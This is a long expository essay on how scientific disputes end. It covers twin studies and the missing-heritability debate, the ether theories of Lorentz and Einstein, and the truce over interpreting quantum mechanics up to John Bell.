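The method assumes that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins in any way that affects the trait. Even a small violation of this assumption matters, because the formula doubles the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. If being treated more alike by parents and teachers adds 0.05 to the correlation for identical twins, the heritability estimate rises by 0.10.

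Researchers also assume that parents do not choose each other for the trait and that genetic effects are additive. If tall people marry tall people, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, and the formula underestimates heritability. If identical twins correlated at 0.60 and fraternal twins at 0.20, the formula would put heritability at 0.80 and the shared environment at −0.20, which is impossible. Such a result suggests that genes act in combination, since fraternal twins are much less likely than identical twins to share a whole combination. Douglas Falconer, for whom the formula is named, rejected it because it ignored non-additive genetic effects.

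Genes can also influence which environments people encounter. William Dickens and James Flynn give basketball as an example. Tall, athletic children are more likely to get coaching and practice, so identical twins raised in different homes may both get them. A twin study may then attribute the benefits of coaching to genes. Lewontin had described a harsher case, in which genes affect skin color, employers discriminate by skin color, and income falls as a result. The equation would show that economic success is heritable, and a reader might never suspect that discrimination was the cause.

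Twin researchers have nevertheless produced very consistent results. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies, covering nearly 18,000 traits, and found an average heritability of 49 percent. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer had already summed up the pattern in 2000 in three "laws" of behavior genetics: all human behavioral traits are heritable, growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes do, and a substantial part of the variation comes from neither genes nor families.

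Turkheimer declared the debate over nature and nurture finished, since everything is heritable. But he did not think the hereditarians, who attribute most differences between people to genes, had won much. Even divorce is heritable in twin studies, and nobody supposes that evolution provided a mechanism for it. If every trait is heritable, learning that a particular one is heritable reveals little about how it develops.

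### An interaction that did not last

If Lewontin was right about interactions, psychologists should be able to find some in people. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues reported a famous example, in which stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with a short version of a gene involved in transporting serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. The finding suggested a way past the opposition between nature and nurture, because neither the gene nor the stress alone explained who became depressed. Other researchers looked for the same interaction in hundreds of studies, with mixed results.

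Richard Border and colleagues retested the gene in 2019, along with 17 others that researchers had often linked to depression, in samples of up to several hundred thousand people. They found no clear evidence that any of these genes affected depression, alone or in combination with stress. As a group, the 18 were no more strongly associated with depression than genes chosen without any theory linking them to it.

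This discredited psychologists' practice of picking a plausible gene and testing it on a few hundred or a few thousand people. Interactions may still be common, because thousands of variants affect depression, each very slightly, and an interaction with any one of them would be very hard to detect. Lewontin's followers could no longer use their best-known human example, but its loss did not refute their general argument.

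### Missing heritability

When geneticists became able to read DNA cheaply, many expected to find the variants behind the heritability reported in twin studies. In a genome-wide association study, they compare people's DNA at hundreds of thousands or millions of points where it differs, looking for variants that are more common in people with a trait. The first results were disappointing. A single variant linked to cognitive ability typically explained less than 0.04 percent of the variance. All the measured variants together explained at most about 25 percent of the variance in IQ, compared with 50 to 70 percent in twin and family studies. By 2008 geneticists were calling this gap "missing heritability".

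The gap had several possible explanations. The missing variants might be too rare for the early studies to detect, genes might act in combinations those studies could not capture, or the twin studies might have mistaken environmental effects for genetic ones. Geneticists were in effect arguing about nature and nurture again, but in a form they could investigate with DNA.

Kong, Thorleifsson and colleagues (2018), in *The nature of nurture*, found one way that environmental effects can look genetic. A parent carries two copies of most genes and passes on only one to each child. The copy that a child did not receive cannot act inside the child's body, but it may still affect the child through its effect on the parent. The team studied 21,637 Icelanders for whom they had the DNA of at least one parent. They calculated separate polygenic scores for the copies that parents had passed on and those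 they had not. These scores add up the small statistical effects of many variants on years of education.

The gene copies that parents had not passed on still predicted how long their children stayed in education, with an effect about 30 percent as large as that of the copies passed on. Kong and colleagues call this "genetic nurture". Subtracting this effect from that of the copies passed on leaves the direct effect of the child's own genes, which explained only 2.45 percent of the variation in education, about half of the 4.98 percent that the score had seemed to explain. The effect of the copies not passed on was nearly the same for fathers as for mothers, so it did not come from the womb. Part of it may arise because people tend to marry others with similar genes for education, but Kong and colleagues estimated that about three quarters was nurture.

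Other researchers have compared siblings, who have the same parents and ancestry, and found that many associations between genes and education or income shrink a good deal. *Intergenerational effects of parental educational attainment on parenting and childhood educational outcomes* reports this from a large sibling study by Laurence Howe and colleagues. Researchers can also use siblings to estimate heritability without comparing identical and fraternal twins. Full siblings share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people, but by chance some pairs share slightly more or less. If the pairs that share more DNA are also more alike, their home cannot be the reason, because chance determined how much they share.

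### The whole-genome study

The largest attempt so far to find the missing heritability appeared online in November 2025 and in print two months later. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, analyzed the complete genomes of 347,630 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British medical database. They excluded close relatives from this part of the study and measured whether people who happened to share slightly more variants were also slightly more alike in 34 traits. For comparison, they also estimated heritability from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. Some of the results were:

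| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from whole genomes |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Score on a short reasoning test | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| White blood cell count | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Number of children | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Length of telomeres (the caps of chromosomes) | 0.38 | 0.13 |

On average, the whole genomes accounted for about 88 percent of the heritability estimated from relatives, with common variants supplying 68 percentage points and rare ones 20. Wainschtein and colleagues warn that the figure for rare variants may be too high, because they had selected traits on which rare variants had a detectable effect. They also found that the estimates for education and the reasoning test needed careful correction for where in Britain people came from. The geneticist Sasha Gusev reports in The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question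 is now (mostly) answered* that the two estimates were between 48 and 61 percent without corrections. They fell to between 32 and 34 percent after corrections for ancestry and then for increasingly detailed geography, while the estimate for height hardly changed.

Both sides claimed victory within weeks, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* recounts. Hereditarians pointed to the 88 percent. Their opponents, whom the article calls nurturists, had long asked why nobody could find all these genes, and now geneticists had found traces of most of them. The nurturists replied that this was 88 percent of a rather small number, because the estimates from relatives were only about 60 percent as high as typical results from twins.

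Gusev argues that twin studies overestimate heritability. He compares three DNA-based methods: one that accounts for parents' genes, one based on siblings, and the whole-genome method. Applied to different sets of traits, each gives an average heritability of about 30 percent. Comparisons of more and less distant relatives give about 41 percent, and twin studies of the same traits give between 50 and 60 percent. The sibling method should also capture rare variants and many interactions, so he thinks neither can explain the gap. He attributes it instead to environmental influences that the twin method counts as genetic.

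The agreement at 30 percent is impressive, but the three studies covered mostly different traits in different populations, and Gusev took his twin figures from other studies. An average can also hide interactions. For body mass index, which compares weight with height, sibling estimates range from 39 to 55 percent, while the other two methods give 29 to 34 percent. Gusev takes this as a sign that interactions matter for weight.

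His case is stronger for education. One analysis of about 80,000 sibling pairs put its heritability at 7.6 percent, with a standard error of 9.5 points. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 25 percent, but is unlikely to be as high as the 41 percent that Wainschtein and colleagues estimated from relatives. The evidence on intelligence is much less clear. Hereditarians note that the UK Biobank's reasoning test was short and unreliable, and that correcting for this would raise the heritability estimate to about 55 percent. The only sibling study of IQ found 75 percent, but that estimate is very uncertain.

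Astral Codex Ten concludes that nobody has won, partly because of the medical traits. Environmental explanations of the gap are plausible for education, but twin studies also give higher figures for blood pressure and blood cell counts. Nobody has a good explanation for that, and spouse choice is unlikely to be the reason for a trait like white blood cell count. The study has largely shown where to find the heritability that appears among ordinary relatives. It is still unclear how far the twin estimates exceed the true figure, and why.

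### One question or several

James Tabery, a philosopher, and Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, think the dispute lasted so long because people used the same words to ask different questions. Keller argued in 2010 that people slid from asking what causes a trait in an individual to asking what causes differences between individuals. Only the second question has a numerical answer, heritability, but people tend to read it as an answer to the first. She thought most of them really wanted to know how easily a trait can be changed, which heritability does not measure.

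In a 2014 book, Tabery traces the confusion over interaction to two research traditions. The statistician R. A. Fisher, who developed the analysis of variance, treated interaction as the part of the variance left over after adding up the separate effects of genes and environments. The biologist Lancelot Hogben treated it as something that happens while an organism develops. *Hazards inherent in interdisciplinary behavioral research* draws the same contrast. Researchers from the two traditions can therefore both be right when one reports that interaction is negligible in a population and the other insists that genes and environment interact in the development of everyone in it.

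On the other side, some hold that behavior genetics answered the question. The psychologist Robert Plomin takes heritability to measure genetic influence on differences between people, and regards the results as one of psychology's main discoveries. Sesardic defends a similar view. Others, such as Kate Lynch and Pierrick Bourrat in *Interpreting Heritability Causally* (2017), make the more modest claim that heritability can have a causal meaning under suitable conditions, while accepting that interaction between genes and environments is a challenge to this.

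The two sides are closer than they sound. In 1969 many educated people believed, as Jensen complained, that differences in IQ were almost entirely environmental. If that claim is about a population, it is a proper scientific claim, and twin and DNA studies both count heavily against it. Behavior geneticists deserve credit for showing this. But the result concerns differences between people in a given population, and it does not answer Keller's question about how easily a trait can be changed.

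Turkheimer and the philosopher Lucas Matthews argue that the missing heritability problem has three parts. Different methods give different estimates of heritability, nobody can accurately predict complex behavior from a person's DNA, and nobody can explain step by step how the DNA contributes to that behavior. Closing the gap between the estimates would do little to solve the other two problems.

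Genetic nurture is also hard to fit into Galton's scheme. Suppose a mother's genes make her more inclined to read aloud, and her son stays in school longer because she read to him. Her genes help explain his schooling even if he did not inherit the relevant copies, but for him they are part of the environment. Kong and colleagues could measure such effects because they asked whose genes were acting and by what route, without first deciding whether the effects counted as nature or nurture.

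## Making an assumption unnecessary: the luminiferous ether

Nineteenth-century physicists had a clear question about how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the medium they thought carried light waves. They designed good experiments, but none gave a speed that other physicists could confirm. In 1905 Albert Einstein showed how to treat light and moving bodies without an ether, and most physicists stopped asking the question. They had not proved that there is no ether, and one version of ether theory still agrees with every experiment that supports Einstein's theory.

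### What the ether was for

The idea of an ether is much older than the wave theory of light. Votsis's *Taking up Space* begins with Aristotle, who thought the heavens consisted of a perfect, unchanging fifth element. Newton wondered whether an ether might cause gravity by pushing bodies together, if it were thinner inside the Sun and planets than in the space between them.

In the early nineteenth century, Thomas Young and Augustin-Jean Fresnel convinced physicists that light is a wave. Sound waves are vibrations of air, so it seemed obvious that light waves were vibrations of something too, which physicists called the ether. Light can be polarized, so it must vibrate across its direction of travel, and only a solid can carry such vibrations. The ether therefore had to be a kind of solid that filled all of space without slowing the planets. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied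 that light is an electromagnetic wave with a fixed speed, *c*. Physicists then also used the ether to explain what this speed was relative to.

The ether seemed to stay still as the Earth passed through it. Astronomers have to tilt their telescopes slightly in the direction of the Earth's motion, as a person walking through vertical rain tilts an umbrella. This effect, called aberration, is easy to explain if the Earth does not drag the ether along. Fresnel assumed that transparent materials such as water drag it only partly. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in flowing water and found the partial drag Fresnel had predicted. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometers per second, so an "ether wind" of roughly that speed should blow through every laboratory.

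### The experiment of 1887

*On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether* (1887) describes how Michelson and Morley looked for this wind. They split a beam of light in two, sent the halves along perpendicular arms to mirrors and back, and recombined them to form bright and dark bands called fringes. If one half falls behind by a whole wavelength, the pattern moves by one fringe.

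Suppose that the wind blows along one arm, of length *L*, at speed *v*. Relative to the apparatus, light travels one way at *c* − *v* and the other way at *c* + *v*, so the round trip takes

*L*/(*c* − *v*) + *L*/(*c* + *v*) = (2*L*/*c*) × 1/(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

In the other arm, the light has to follow a slanting path to keep up with the moving mirrors. By Pythagoras's theorem, its round trip takes

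(2*L*/*c*) × 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

which is slightly less. For small speeds, the difference amounts to a distance of about *Lv*²/*c*². Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees makes the arms change places, so the total shift is twice as large. In fringes of wavelength λ, it is

2*Lv*²/(λ*c*²).

Mirrors reflected the light back and forth to extend *L* to about 11 meters. The Earth's orbital speed is one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so *v*²/*c*² is 10⁻⁸. For yellowish light with a wavelength of 550 nanometers, the shift should be 2 × 11 × 10⁻⁸ / (550 × 10⁻⁹), or 0.4 of a fringe.

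Michelson had tried this in 1881 with a smaller instrument, but he had overlooked the slanting path and so expected twice the correct shift. The corrected figure, 0.04 of a fringe, was too small for him to detect reliably. In 1887 he and Morley mounted the mirrors on a block of stone 1.5 meters square, floating on mercury. As the block turned, once every six minutes, they read the position of the fringes at sixteen points in each turn. They took these readings at noon and in the early evening over several days in July.

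They concluded that the shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected 0.4, and probably less than a fortieth. Because the shift depends on the square of the wind's speed, the limit on the speed itself is weaker. The wind had to be slower than a quarter of the Earth's orbital speed, and was probably slower than a sixth.

Michelson and Morley thought they had refuted Fresnel's explanation of aberration, but they did not conclude that the ether does not exist. They worried that the motion of the whole solar system might have happened to cancel the Earth's orbital motion in the month they took their measurements, so they planned to repeat the experiment every three months, but never did. They added that the ether wind might be noticeable on a mountain peak.

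If the Earth dragged the nearby ether along completely, there would be no wind to find. But then it would be hard to explain aberration. No ether theory of the time accounted for everything:

| Theory | Aberration | Fizeau's flowing water | No ether wind in 1887 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether at rest, partly dragged by transparent materials (Fresnel) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ether fully dragged by matter (Heinrich Hertz) | No | No | Yes |

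### How the ether survived

The Irish physicist George FitzGerald proposed a solution in 1889, and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz proposed it independently in 1892. They suggested that bodies moving through the ether shrink in the direction of motion by the factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

The effect is easier to follow at a higher speed. Suppose each arm is one light-second long (the distance light covers in a second) and the apparatus moves through the ether at 60 percent of the speed of light. Then 1 − *v*²/*c*² is 0.64, and its square root is 0.8. Light takes 2/0.64 = 3.125 seconds to travel along the direction of motion and back, but only 2/0.8 = 2.5 seconds to travel across it and back. If the arm along the motion shrinks to 0.8 of its length, the round trip along it takes 0.8 × 3.125 = 2.5 seconds. The two halves of the beam then return together, so the fringes do not move.

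At the Earth's orbital speed, an 11-meter arm would shrink by about 55 nanometers, and the Earth's diameter by about 6 centimeters. Nobody could detect this with a ruler, because the ruler would shrink too, as in the story of the world that halves in size each night.

The proposal had some basis in physics, though it may sound like an excuse. Oliver Heaviside had calculated how motion distorts the electric field around a charged body. If the forces that hold a solid together behave like electric forces, a solid would probably change shape at least slightly when it moves.

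Shrinking alone does not hide the ether completely. In the example, light takes 2.5 seconds for a round trip that would take 2 seconds in an apparatus at rest, and a good clock could reveal the difference. In 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this kind of effect as the Earth's speed changed, using an apparatus with arms of unequal length, and found none. Moving clocks must therefore also slow down by the same factor, which is 0.8 in this example.

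Lorentz's theory already included this. In 1904 he published the equations that physicists now call the Lorentz transformations:

*x*′ = (*x* − *vt*)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)  and  *t*′ = (*t* − *vx*/*c*²)/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

Here *x* and *t* are position and time for an observer at rest in the ether, and *x*′ and *t*′ are those for an observer moving through it. The term *vx*/*c*² makes *t*′ depend on position. Lorentz had introduced an early version of this "local time" in the 1890s as a mathematical aid. According to *Similarities between the speed limit in relativity and the sound barrier* (Salmon, 2026), Henri Poincaré recognized, from 1900 on, that moving clocks actually show local time.

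### Why nobody can detect Lorentz's ether

In Lorentz's theory, a spaceship moving through the ether at 60 percent of the speed of light shrinks to 0.8 light-seconds if its crew measure its length as one light-second. They set the clocks at its two ends with a flash of light from the middle, assuming that light takes equally long to reach both. But the rear moves toward the flash, which reaches it after 0.25 seconds, while the front moves away from the flash, which takes a full second to reach it. The crew therefore start the front clock 0.75 seconds too late. Since their clocks run at 0.8 of the normal rate, the front clock stays 0.6 seconds behind the rear clock.

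The crew then time a signal from one end of the ship to the other:

| | Rear to front | Front to rear |
|---|---|---|
| True travel time, in seconds | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Time that passes on a slowed clock | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Effect of the front clock being behind | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Travel time the crew measure | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The crew find that light crosses their one-light-second ship in exactly one second in both directions, as if they were at rest in the ether. The crew of any other ship would find the same. The shrinking also seems mutual. If the crew measure a ruler that really is at rest in the ether, their clocks disagree, so they mark its ends at slightly different moments and conclude that the ruler is short.

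This works for light and electricity. To make the ether undetectable by any other kind of measurement, Lorentz also had to assume that all other forces and the masses of particles change with speed in a matching way. With that assumption, his theory and Einstein's are empirically equivalent. *Does special relativity theory tell us anything new about space and time?* gives the example of a rod, for which both theories predict the same measured length.

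### Einstein's two postulates

Einstein arrived at these equations differently. According to the editors' notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, he later recalled that in 1905 he knew Lorentz's work of 1895 but not what followed it. His paper opens with a magnet and a loop of wire. Moving the magnet toward the wire produces the same current as moving the wire toward the magnet at the same speed, but physicists explained the current differently depending on which object was at rest in the ether.

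Einstein (1905) replaced this with two postulates. The laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant speed in a straight line, and light in empty space always travels at speed *c*, however its source moves. He wrote that an ether at absolute rest would prove to be "superfluous".

The spaceship's crew send light to a mirror one light-second to the side and get it back after 2 seconds. An observer who sees the ship pass at 60 percent of the speed of light sees the light follow a slanting path 2.5 light-seconds long. If light has the same speed for both, 2.5 seconds must pass for the observer while 2 seconds pass on board. Light sent to a mirror one light-second ahead must also return after 2 seconds on board, and so after 2.5 seconds for the observer. This is possible only if the observer measures the distance between the crew and that mirror as 0.8 light-seconds instead of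 one.

Einstein's theory gives the same numbers as Lorentz's but reverses the reasoning. Lorentz had assumed that moving bodies shrink and moving clocks run slow, and concluded that everyone would measure the same speed of light. Einstein started from that conclusion and derived the shrinking and the slowing from it. In his theory the crew and the observer each find the other's clocks slow, and there is no fact about which of them is really moving.

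### What the experiments refuted

Michelson and Morley disproved, or very nearly disproved, a stationary ether through which bodies move without changing their length. They are often said to have disproved the ether altogether, but Lorentz's ether survived because his theory predicts that the interference fringes will not move. After 1905 physicists found that their theories needed neither kind of ether, which left open whether one exists.

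The dispute over the ether ended by reframing. Physicists had asked how fast the Earth moves through the ether. In Einstein's theory that question has no answer, and in Lorentz's it has one that nobody can ever find. Physicists began to ask instead which laws keep the same form for all observers in steady motion, a question they could work on whatever they thought about the ether.

Salmon says most theoretical physicists had accepted Einstein's theory by about 1911. Salmon holds that all the arguments for preferring it to Lorentz's have been about qualities such as economy and explanatory power, since no experiment could decide between them. Yet Lorentz himself had advised choosing between hypotheses about the ether by experiment rather than simplicity, in a passage that Michelson and Morley quote in their paper. *Scientific Measurement and the Case of Einstein vs Lorentz* (Aguilar Sandoval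 2022) offers another explanation of Einstein's success, that he built on the stability of measurements of the speed of light.

One could also argue that there was no choice to make because the two theories are the same. *Lorentz's theory and special relativity are completely identical* defends this view. By the "length" of a moving rod, Lorentz meant its length measured from the ether, corrected for any shrinking of the rulers. Einstein meant the length an observer measures with their own rulers and clocks. Someone who gives these two quantities different names can accept everything both theories predict about each. *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz* (2019) takes the opposite view.

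Chalmers's test suggests that the dispute was only partly verbal. If Lorentz and Einstein could not use the words "length" and "time", they would agree about every instrument reading. They would still disagree about whether one state of motion differs from all the others, although no instrument can reveal which one it is.

### The slow end

Lorentz used Einstein's mathematics but believed until his death in 1928 that there is a real state of rest. In 1912, Poincaré still called light a vibration of the ether. He thought physicists had adopted the new way of measuring space and time because it was convenient, not because the facts required it.

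Einstein continued to use the word "ether". In his inaugural lecture at Leiden, *Ether and the Theory of Relativity*, Einstein (1920) remarked that immobility was the only mechanical property Lorentz had left the ether. Special relativity took that away too. Einstein said the theory does not require anyone to deny the ether, only to stop asking how it moves. He compared the ether to water whose surface people can watch but whose particles they cannot track. They could still call the water a medium, but they would have no grounds for thinking that it consists of moving particles.

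Einstein also had a positive reason for keeping an ether. In general relativity, his theory of gravitation, matter affects the geometry of space and time, which in turn affects how bodies move. Empty space therefore has physical properties, and he was willing to call it an ether. Physicists today usually call it spacetime. Fresnel and Lorentz would hardly have recognized it, since it has no parts that can be tracked over time and no state of motion.

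Much of the old theory also survived with a different explanation. Poincaré's favorite example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* discusses, was Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. Fresnel explained them by movements of the ether, and Maxwell's followers by electric and magnetic fields, but the equations stayed the same.

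Meanwhile, Dayton Miller, who had worked with Morley, took a much larger instrument up Mount Wilson in California and made thousands of measurements there in the 1920s. He reported an effect equivalent to an ether wind of about 10 kilometers per second. If correct, this would have refuted Lorentz's theory as well as Einstein's, because both predict no effect. Others could not reproduce it. In 1930 Georg Joos, working in Germany, put the upper limit on any such wind at about 1.5 kilometers per second. In 1955 Robert Shankland and three colleagues reanalyzed Miller's records and attributed his effect partly to chance and mostly to small temperature differences in the building. By then most physicists had long since stopped worrying about Miller's claim.

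In 1951 the physicist Paul Dirac suggested in *Nature* that the case against the ether was out of date. Physicists had rejected the ether because it must have a definite velocity at each point, which would single out one state of motion. Dirac argued that in quantum mechanics the velocity can be uncertain, with all possible values equally likely, so that no state of motion is singled out. Few physicists took up the idea.

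Some present-day theories explicitly bring back a preferred state of motion. In "Einstein-aether" theory, which Ted Jacobson and David Mattingly proposed in 2001, a field throughout space defines a state of rest at every point and affects gravity. Unlike Lorentz's ether, this field should have detectable effects. In many versions of the theory, gravitational waves and light travel at different speeds. Astronomers ruled out many of these versions in 2017, when gravitational waves and gamma rays from colliding neutron stars reached the Earth within two seconds of each other after traveling for about 130 million years, which showed that their speeds are almost exactly the same. Physicists also still repeat the 1887 experiment in new forms, comparing electromagnetic waves in different directions. Moritz Nagel and colleagues reported in 2015 that the speed of light does not vary with direction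 by more than roughly one part in a billion billion, a limit about a hundred million times stricter than Michelson and Morley's.

Astronomers know how fast the Sun moves relative to the radiation left over from the early universe, about 370 kilometers per second. If an ether were at rest relative to this radiation and bodies did not shrink, Michelson and Morley could have seen a shift of about 60 fringes. But the radiation is only a convenient reference point, as the ground is for a driver. The known laws of physics are the same for someone moving relative to the radiation.

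### Reasons for leaving the ether out

The most familiar argument for preferring Einstein's theory to Lorentz's is simplicity. Lorentz's theory makes the same predictions but adds a state of rest that nobody can identify. Einstein told his Leiden audience that a theorist finds it "intolerable" to single out one state of motion when nothing in experience does so, though he admitted that this was not a logical objection. Defenders of Lorentz, often called neo-Lorentzians, reply that the world need not be simple and that their theory gives a physical reason why rods shrink. Some want a state of rest for other reasons, for instance because they think there is a single present moment throughout the universe, or because certain interpretations of quantum mechanics seem to need such a state.

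The historian of physics Michel Janssen treats Lorentz's and Einstein's theories as competing interpretations of one mathematical fact, that Maxwell's equations keep their form under the Lorentz transformations. Lorentz could prove this for electricity and magnetism, but he had to assume that everything else in nature follows the same pattern. Physicists have since discovered other forces, including the weak nuclear force, through which a short-lived particle called the muon decays. Fast muons live longer by exactly the factor by which a moving clock slows. Einstein's theory requires every force to behave this way, whereas in Lorentz's theory the muon's behavior is one more in a series of coincidences that all happen to hide the ether.

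Neo-Lorentzians can answer that Einstein postulated the pattern shared by all physical laws without explaining it. His followers usually say that the geometry of spacetime explains it. The philosopher Harvey Brown, who has no wish to bring back the ether, thinks the geometry only summarizes how rods and clocks behave. This is a fair criticism of the usual explanation, but it does not help Lorentz much, because both sides have to accept the shared pattern and he also has to add an ether that the pattern makes undetectable.

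In 1908 Hermann Minkowski recast Einstein's theory as a geometry of four-dimensional spacetime, which Einstein later used in general relativity, his theory of gravitation. It is hard to see how anyone would have reached general relativity from Lorentz's ether. But a neo-Lorentzian can still pick out a state of rest within general relativity, so the fruitfulness of Einstein's theory helps explain why physicists chose it more than it shows that Lorentz was wrong.

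Acuña (2013), in *On the Empirical Equivalence Between Special Relativity and Lorentz's Ether Theory*, thinks that none of these virtues can force an objective choice between the two theories, but that evidence can, even though they make the same predictions. He draws on an argument by Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin that observations can support a theory without being among its predictions. For example, evidence for a broader theory may also support a narrower one that it contains. Evidence for general relativity seems to support special relativity in this way, because general relativity reduces to special relativity where gravity is negligible, but neo-Lorentzians who accept general relativity with a hidden state of rest could claim the same evidence.

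Being superfluous is a good reason to leave something out of a theory, but a weaker reason to deny that it exists. Around 1900 some scientists thought that physics could also do without atoms, which they regarded as a useful aid for finding equations. Within about ten years, Einstein's explanation of the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid and Jean Perrin's measurements had persuaded most of the leading doubters that atoms exist. Perrin's measurements could provide evidence for atoms because atoms of a definite size visibly affect how the particles move. Lorentz's ether can never be confirmed in this way, because an experiment that revealed a state of rest would prove his theory false.

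## Agreeing to leave a question aside: the interpretation of quantum mechanics

Physicists soon chose Einstein's theory over Lorentz's, although the two were empirically equivalent. They have never settled on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light that dates from the 1920s, though they have had several empirically equivalent ones since the 1950s. For decades most physicists used the same rules to calculate results and left philosophers to ask what the rules meant. That began to change after 1964, when the physicist John Bell showed that experiments could decide part of the question.

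### The measurement problem

A wavefunction describes the state of a quantum object and changes over time according to an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. The object can be in a superposition, a combination of states that seem to exclude each other. For example, a silver atom has a property called spin that can be up, down, or a superposition of both, written α(up) + β(down).

Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, works through what happens when somebody measures such an atom. Suppose a device reads "up" whenever the atom is up and "down" whenever it is down. Schrödinger's equation is linear, so a combination of starting states leads to the same combination of end states:

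α(up) + β(down) → α(up, device reads "up") + β(down, device reads "down").

The device is now in a superposition too, and so is anyone who looks at it. Yet experimenters only ever see one reading. They predict the probability of each reading with a separate rule, which works extremely well. It gives "up" a probability of α² and "down" β², so if α is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the probabilities are 36 and 64 percent. The measurement problem is to explain how one reading can come from an equation that keeps both.

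The main answers are as follows:

| | What happens to the two readings | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen interpretation (Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, 1920s) | The measurement leaves one of them, at random | Standard |
| David Bohm (1952) | Particles have definite positions all along, and a wave guides them to one reading | Standard |
| Hugh Everett (1957) | Both occur, in branches of the world that no longer noticeably affect each other | Standard |
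| Spontaneous collapse (1980s) | A modified equation removes one of them at random | Slightly different |

Each interpretation has a well-known weakness, and *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) lists several. Supporters of the Copenhagen interpretation do not explain exactly what counts as a measurement. Some of them now hold an "epistemic" view, in which the wavefunction only represents information, so its collapse is no more mysterious than learning something new. But they then have to say what the information is about.

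In Bohm's theory, the result of a measurement depends on the particles' starting positions, which nobody can know exactly. Physicists call such unknown quantities hidden variables. The theory's drawback is that adjusting an instrument in one place can instantly affect a particle far away.

Everett's interpretation has difficulty with probability, because if both readings occur, it is not obvious what a 36 percent chance of "up" means. Tegmark answers this for equal chances by counting branches. After ten measurements there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches, and in 672 of them the observer has seen "up" four, five or six times, much as with a fair coin. But there are also 1,024 branches when the chance of "up" is 36 percent, and counting them equally would still suggest 50 percent. Everett's supporters therefore need a reason to give the branches different weights, and critics dispute whether they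 have one.

Collapse theories solve the problem by changing the physics. In the first widely discussed version, published in 1986, each particle's wavefunction contracts around one place about once in 10¹⁶ seconds, or 300 million years. A single atom's wavefunction would almost never collapse during an experiment. But a pointer might contain 10²³ particles, and the collapse of any one of them fixes the position of the whole pointer. On average, the first collapse would happen within a ten-millionth of a second.

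Tegmark points out that the first three views give the same recipe for calculating results, except in one far-fetched thought experiment. Only collapse theories change the recipe, so they are the only ones that ordinary experiments could test.

### The truce

Physicists began to treat the question as philosophy. In *Quantum Mechanics*, an influential textbook first published in 1958, Albert Messiah wrote that no further experiment could decide the controversy. Freire (2006), in *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory*, quotes this along with harsher remarks. Wolfgang Pauli, a founder of quantum mechanics, called Bohm's hidden variables "artificial metaphysics". Even Fritz Bopp, who was developing his own alternative interpretation, told a conference in 1957 that those present had been doing metaphysics. Bohm and his allies unintentionally encouraged this view by advertising the philosophical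 advantages of a theory that predicted nothing new.

Many physicists also believed that hidden variables were impossible, because the mathematician John von Neumann had published a proof of this in 1932. His crucial assumption was that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages. This is true in quantum mechanics, and he required it of hidden variables as well.

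Bell later illustrated this with the spin of an atom, which is always +1 or −1 in suitable units, whatever the direction of measurement. In quantum mechanics, the spin along a diagonal is the sum of the horizontal and vertical spins divided by √2. If hidden variables fixed all three values and the values had to obey the same relation, the diagonal spin would be 0 or about ±1.4. But it is always +1 or −1, so hidden variables of this kind cannot exist.

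Bell objected that nobody can measure all three spins at once, because each requires a different magnet position. The values for a single atom need not add up, as long as the averages over many atoms do. Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, had criticized the same step in 1935, but few physicists noticed. Bell wrote that he "saw the impossible done" in 1952, when Bohm's theory provided a counterexample.

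The success of the calculations gave the truce better support. Physicists could explain chemical bonds, semiconductors and nuclear reactions without deciding what a wavefunction is. Larger classes also helped. The historian David Kaiser found that American physics classes grew rapidly after 1945, and that professors with large classes spent less time on interpretation than those with small ones. They preferred calculations, which were easier to set and grade for a hundred students.

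The truce's usual motto, "Shut up and calculate!", is much more recent. Mermin, in *What's Wrong with This Pillow?*, a magazine column of April 1989, used it to sum up the Copenhagen interpretation as he understood it, and added that he would not shut up. Many people attribute the phrase to the physicist Richard Feynman. Mermin (2004), in *Could Feynman Have Said This?*, found about a dozen websites that did so, all without a source. Mermin had been thinking of his own professors at Harvard, who warned him that he would never get a doctorate if he let frivolities like questions of interpretation distract him.

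It is hard to say how much the truce harmed Bohm and Everett. Princeton had already let Bohm's contract lapse in 1951, after he refused to answer a congressional committee's questions about communism, and he had moved to Brazil. His exile was political, but it made it harder for him to defend his theory. Everett's dissertation lost a passage that treated the Copenhagen interpretation as only one of several possible interpretations. He had taken a job at the Pentagon before the published version appeared in 1957, and he never returned to academic physics. His theory went almost unnoticed for about a decade, which is unlikely to have encouraged him to return.

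### Bell's theorem

Bell worked on particle physics and accelerator design. When he started his doctorate in 1953, he offered his supervisor, Rudolf Peierls, a talk on either accelerators or the foundations of quantum theory, and Peierls chose accelerators. Bell did not return to hidden variables until ten years later, during a leave of absence in the United States.

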